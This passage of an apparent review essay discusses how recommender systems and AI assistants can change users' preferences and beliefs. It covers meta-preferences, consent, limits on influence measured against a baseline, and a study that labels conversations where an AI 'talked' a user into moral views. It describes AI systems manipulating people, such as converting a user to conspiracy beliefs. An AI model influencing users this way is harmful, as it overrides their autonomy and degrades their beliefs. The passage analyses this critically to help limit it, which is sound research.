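Ashton and Franklin propose using these *meta-preferences* directly. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and wish she liked it. They argue that people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes, so a method that only measures whether the system caused a shift can't tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Their criticism applies to the 2022 penalty, which used a random feed to define how preferences would naturally develop.

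People have several kinds of meta-preference. Some dislike a taste they have but are happy to keep it as a guilty pleasure. People also care about how their tastes change, and usually accept a taste they developed deliberately more readily than one someone else instilled in them. Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for users' consent before showing them something likely to change them, much as film ratings warn viewers.

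Meta-preferences would help with the cases of Bob and Diana. If Diana, when tired, wishes she were someone who exercised, and Bob, in his ordinary state, has no wish to believe in conspiracies, a system that knows this can treat the two cases differently. Meta-preferences are also more stable than ordinary preferences, according to Ashton and Franklin. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy.

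There are several objections.

- *A system can change meta-preferences too.* Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could first change what users want to want and then change their preferences with their approval. They don't know how easy this would be.
- *There may be no natural place to stop.* *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes the wish for one's preferences to be consistent as a third-order preference. The paper also argues that judging people by what they would want after calm, informed reflection doesn't avoid the problem, because valuing calm reflection is itself a meta-preference.
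- *Some experiences change both levels.* Ashton and Franklin give the example of a chronic illness. A person's earlier wishes about how she should change may then be a poor guide.
- *Consent requires a forecast.* A film rating describes the film, not what it will do to a particular viewer. A recommender would have to predict each user's change in values, which is harder than detecting a change that has already happened.
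- *Meta-preferences are hard to measure.* The company has to infer them from answers or behavior, and both can be strategic or rest on false beliefs.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) shows that a system can handle changes in a person's beliefs by serving the preferences she would have if she were well informed. This approach doesn't settle how to help someone whose informed preferences change, and a system that follows her current preferences risks manipulating them.

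#### Work from 2026

Kanwal and Tran turn meta-preferences into limits on what a system may do while it tries to improve someone's well-being. They model preferences and beliefs as separate quantities, both of which can change. Besides preserving options, they propose four limits:

- The system shouldn't create lasting conflict between a person's momentary wants, goals, identity and deeper values.
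- The person should endorse what happened when she looks back at the end.
- Her preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would have gone under a chosen baseline.
- Her factual beliefs shouldn't become less accurate, on average, because of the system.

Looking back at the end has the same weakness as final reward, since a converted Bob would approve of his conversion. The limit on influence is meant to prevent this. It adds up the distance from the baseline at every step, so a lasting change is counted repeatedly. If the assistant raises a customer's taste for chili by 0.3 and it stays there for 12 months, the monthly total is 3.6, even though the taste didn't change after the first month. Kanwal and Tran add a second cap that they describe as a limit on speed, but their formula limits the distance at any one time. A cap of 0.3 would therefore allow a sudden change of 0.3 but not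 a gradual change to 0.5.

A holdout can provide the baseline for a group of customers, but the company still has to decide whether that baseline is the right one. Kanwal and Tran say that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction. They describe the five limits as one possible set and don't specify the size of each limit. They haven't tested the framework on people.

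They also criticize ParetoUD for always allowing inaction, but this criticism is only partly right. Inaction always meets the requirement that a policy be no worse than inaction, but the rule excludes it when another policy is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. Their broader complaint, that the rule would often recommend doing nothing, matches what Carroll and colleagues say.

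*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, applies a kind of endorsement test to conversations. Under its labeling instructions, a change in someone's moral views counts as distortion only if there is explicit evidence that the AI caused it, such as the user feeling "talked into" a position or later saying that it wasn't authentic. Regret with no link to the AI doesn't count, and neither do changes that the user credits to a therapist.

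This standard does not count every change that follows a conversation as the system's fault. But it also misses people who are happy with how the AI changed them, so it probably undercounts cases.

The meal service could ask customers before launch which changes they would welcome, for example whether they would like to come to enjoy spicier food. The assistant can't have influenced those answers. But if the company follows them for years, it will again be relying on initial preferences, this time about how people want to change. So it should ask again from time to time, and look more closely when a customer approves of a change she had previously ruled out.
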